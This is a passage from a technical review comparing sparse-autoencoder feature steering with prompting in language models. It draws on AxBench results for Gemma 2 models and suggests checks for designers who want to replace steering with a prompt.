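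Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. A designer can easily activate the "primary" feature with a prompt, but this only adds the information that "primary" appeared in the input. The "hair" feature can change the output, but the word "hair" may not activate it, just as words about war may not activate the feature that responds to bidding and promotes output about war.

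A related problem is that a feature that activates on a word becomes active only once the word is there, which is too late to help produce that occurrence. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared ways of finding a direction for a given concept in ten models. Intervening on SAE features selected by their activations on the relevant word changed the probability of the target by 0.050 on average, compared with 0.075 for features selected by their activations just before the word. Directions computed from activations were best at detecting concepts, while those computed from gradients were best at changing the output.

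### Prompting and steering on the same concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with steering on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the team put this instruction before an ordinary user request. For SAE steering, they added the feature's direction to the model's activations. They tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best using five requests and tested it on five others.

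A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the request, and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0. For example, an answer that repeats "bridge" 50 times scores 0 if it is rated 0 for fluency. The team also used AUC to measure how well each method detects the concept in existing text. The table shows averages over the four layers.

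| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained on example answers (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows matter most for input design. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. So accurately describing what activates a feature doesn't guarantee that the feature will produce the concept.

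The results don't show that prompting works by activating these features more effectively, because Wu and colleagues didn't report the features' activations under the prompts.

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The next table shows their results alongside those of Wu and colleagues and the best result from Heyman and Vandeputte, who trained their method on AxBench's example answers.

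| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Steering trained to imitate prompting | 1.120 | – |
| SAE features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selecting features raised Arad and colleagues' scores by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31, compared with their own unfiltered results. They emphasise that their scores are about three times the original ones, but part of that increase appeared before they removed any features, perhaps because they sampled different requests. Even the selected features scored only about half as high as prompting. Removing features also reduces the number of concepts covered, so the one a designer needs may be missing.

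Researchers have since found better ways to choose features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports higher steering scores for features selected by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and relabelled SAE features using labelled examples and came close to AxBench's score for LoRA. But LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original test, well below prompting.

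Some steering methods now do better than prompting. In Gemma 2 2B, the method from Heyman and Vandeputte scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting, though its answers were less relevant to the requests. The method learned from answers written by a stronger language model, which may explain part of its lead. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that prompting does better than its steering method on AxBench, but worse on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. Which approach works better therefore depends on the behaviour, and AxBench covers mostly narrow concepts taken from SAE features.

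### Checks before replacing steering with a prompt

Steering may set a feature to an activation that no text can produce, so a designer should first repeat the steering experiment at the activation the best prompt achieves. If the effect disappears, the prompt probably won't work through that feature either. A gradient search can help determine whether any other text activates the feature more strongly.

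The two methods can also differ in where the feature is active. Steering often acts on every token, including those the model writes, while a prompt may activate the feature on one word but not during the answer. The designer can record the feature's activation at each token under the prompt, then clamp it to similar values at the corresponding points after a neutral prompt. If this produces the target output, activating the feature at those levels is enough.

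As with the edited photographs, the designer can test whether the prompt depends on the feature to elicit the target output by running the designed prompt with the feature clamped to its values under the neutral prompt. Doing the same with an unrelated feature of similar strength shows whether clamping simply damages the model.

If only the output matters, the designer should also try asking for it directly. On AxBench, a plain instruction did far better than steering with SAE features, so a prompt designed to activate a feature is worth the effort only if it works better than a direct request.
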